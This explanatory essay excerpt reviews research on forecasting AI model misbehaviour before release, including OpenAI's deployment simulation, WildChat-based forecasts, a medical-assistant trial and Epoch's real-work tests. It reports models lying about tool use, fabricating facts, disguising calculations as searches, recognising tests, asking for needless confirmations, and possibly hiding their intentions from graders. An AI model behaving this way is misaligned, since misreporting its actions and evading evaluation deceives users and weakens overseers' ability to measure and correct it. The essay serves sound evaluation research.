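The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved content the model should not produce, such as harassment or help with violence, and most of the rest were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. The sample excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold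 for those.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly 100% of traditional tests. The traditional tests were often recognizable by their exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". In this comparison, however, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from an older model, and a future model might detect that they are not its own.

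### How good the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused failures. When the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, and the difficult prompts did so 54% of the time. Across all kinds of misbehaviour that changed that much, including those the difficult prompts don't cover, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

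The 92% and 54% are 12 and 7 correct predictions out of only 13 cases. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where the prompts produced no failures in any model and so gave no predicted direction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. Across all 27 changes in disallowed content, large and small, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16. The simulation is still more accurate, but by a smaller margin than the headline figures suggest.

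The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so that a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much worse than that:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
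| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using a web browser tool to do sums while pretending to search. The forecast rate was about 21 times too low, and the forecast got the direction of change wrong. But the simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple.

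Before seeing the results, the team registered the prediction that the simulation would beat an assumption of no change, which takes GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4. It did not (p = 0.66). The measure was the negative log-likelihood, averaged over the 20 kinds of misbehaviour:

$$-\left[\hat\theta \log p + (1-\hat\theta)\log(1-p)\right]$$

Here p is the forecast rate and θ̂ is the rate observed after release. Lower values are better, and the minimum occurs when p = θ̂.

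This measure gives most weight to common misbehaviour. The forecast was too low by a factor of 3.5 for extremism and 2.5 for fabricated facts, but the second error counts about 40 times as much because fabricated facts are much more common. The overall result therefore depends on a few categories. Excluding fabricated facts would have made the simulation more accurate on average than the assumption of no change, while excluding lying about tools would have left it much further behind.

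Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It came closer to the actual rate than the assumption of no change did for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. But choosing cases because their rates changed puts the assumption of no change at a disadvantage, and a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change.

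Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before any of them had looked at the outcomes. The results above use the April forecasts. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either the assumption of no change or the difficult prompts. The April forecasts did beat the difficult prompts (p = 0.047 after the team corrected an error in the comparison), but the team doesn't treat this as confirmation because it made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

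### Separating the simulator from the conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the simulator doesn't run the model as ChatGPT would, or because the old conversations differ from the new ones. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4.

Suppose GPT-5.4 misbehaves in 60 of every 100,000 real replies, but replaying its own conversations gives a rate of 20. The model and conversations are the same as in real use, so this error, a factor of 3, must come from the simulator. Replaying GPT-5.2's conversations instead gives a rate of 10, so using older conversations adds a factor of 2. The forecast of 10 is therefore too low by a factor of 3 × 2 = 6. If the older conversations had given a rate of 40, the two errors would have partly cancelled, and the forecast would have been too low by a factor of only 1.5.

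The simulator caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulator, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was running the model through different software from the one that serves ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this. The fault resembles the image format in Toronto. A developer can look for such faults before a release by replaying the current model's conversations with that same model.

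Old conversations mattered less here, but the GPT-5 models were fairly similar to one another. How people use a model also changes while it is in service. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although changes to the system around the model may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling only the most recent conversations.

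Agents, which run commands and edit files, are harder to simulate. Giving an unreleased agent access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so the researchers had another model simulate the results of its commands. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator could use the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past results and read-only access to online services. At 50%, the judge would be doing no better than chance, though a better judge might still be able to tell the sessions apart.

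### One grader for the forecast and the outcome

GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated replies and the real ones, which makes the two rates comparable but hides any bias in the grader. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 replies are harassing, in both the simulation and real use, and the grader detects only half of them. The forecast and the measured rate will both be 50 per 100,000, so the forecast will look perfect even though the true rate is twice as high. The inspectors who ignored panelled houses would have confirmed their own model in the same way. As with any automatic grader, a developer can correct the rates by having people label a random sample of replies.

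Some of the definitions also depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. For example, a reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the statement is untrue. If a later model wrote down less of its reasoning, its measured rate of fabrication would fall even if its replies were false just as often. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

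### Rare failures and new kinds of use

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily. Developers can oversample risky conversations and weight the results by how often those conversations occur in real use, or write prompts designed to provoke the failure, but both approaches require some idea of what triggers it.

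The search for new kinds of misbehaviour is also limited. For GPT-5.4, it covered about 700,000 real conversations and found nothing new. The team took this as evidence that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, assuming that the search would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. The support for that assumption is weak. The search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but the team checked this only after the release, and calculator hacking was fairly common.

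Old conversations also can't contain requests that people make only once a new feature exists. If a new model can book flights, nobody will have asked the old one to change a booking it made. Reweighting doesn't help because there are no examples of these requests to reweight, just as it couldn't help a hospital whose training data contained no older patients.

### A version for outsiders

Only the developer has its users' private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT.

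Williams and colleagues reported that forecasts from WildChat for three GPT-5 models were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance and impressive for such old conversations, but weak support for choosing between two models. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with tools and long tasks, which few people used chatbots for in 2023.

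They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. They acknowledge that this judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge ranked the models almost identically, but it was also from OpenAI and could have the same bias. Judges from other companies would be a better check.

### Good answers that people don't use

An accurate forecast of a model's replies doesn't show whether those replies help anyone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read descriptions of everyday medical problems, then decided what care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might be responsible. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used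 whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using the models were no better than the control group at choosing care. They were worse at naming conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high.

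In the transcripts, many people left out important symptoms. The first message gave only part of the necessary information in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations. Even when they did, people often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions, about two thirds of which were wrong.

Replaying real conversations would capture the first loss, because real messages already leave things out, but it would miss the second, which happens after the reply. Simulated users don't solve the problem either. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its success on a given medical problem was unrelated to real people's success on it.

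The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions and give clearer advice. The participants were also imagining an illness, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully or pay more attention to the answer. But a higher score for a newer model working alone wouldn't show whether people do better with it, since the 2024 models already scored 94.9% on their own.

### Benchmark scores and real work

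A model can also lead on benchmarks and still fall short of what an employer expects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch gave these two and four other models tasks from its own work, and that none of the six met the standard it expects of its employees.

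The employee standard may not be the main reason for the poor results, because the tasks also differ from those in benchmarks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, while Epoch's tasks require models to gather context and use tools. METR's study of code changes better isolated the effect of the grader, because maintainers judged the same changes that had passed the automated tests. Epoch could do something similar by scoring each task both automatically and against its employee standard.

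The number of tasks is also small. An earlier round in October used 11 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong and colleagues report that the leaders in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. With 11 equally weighted tasks, scoring 50 points higher on one task raises a model's average by about 4.5 points, so a small gap between two models means little.
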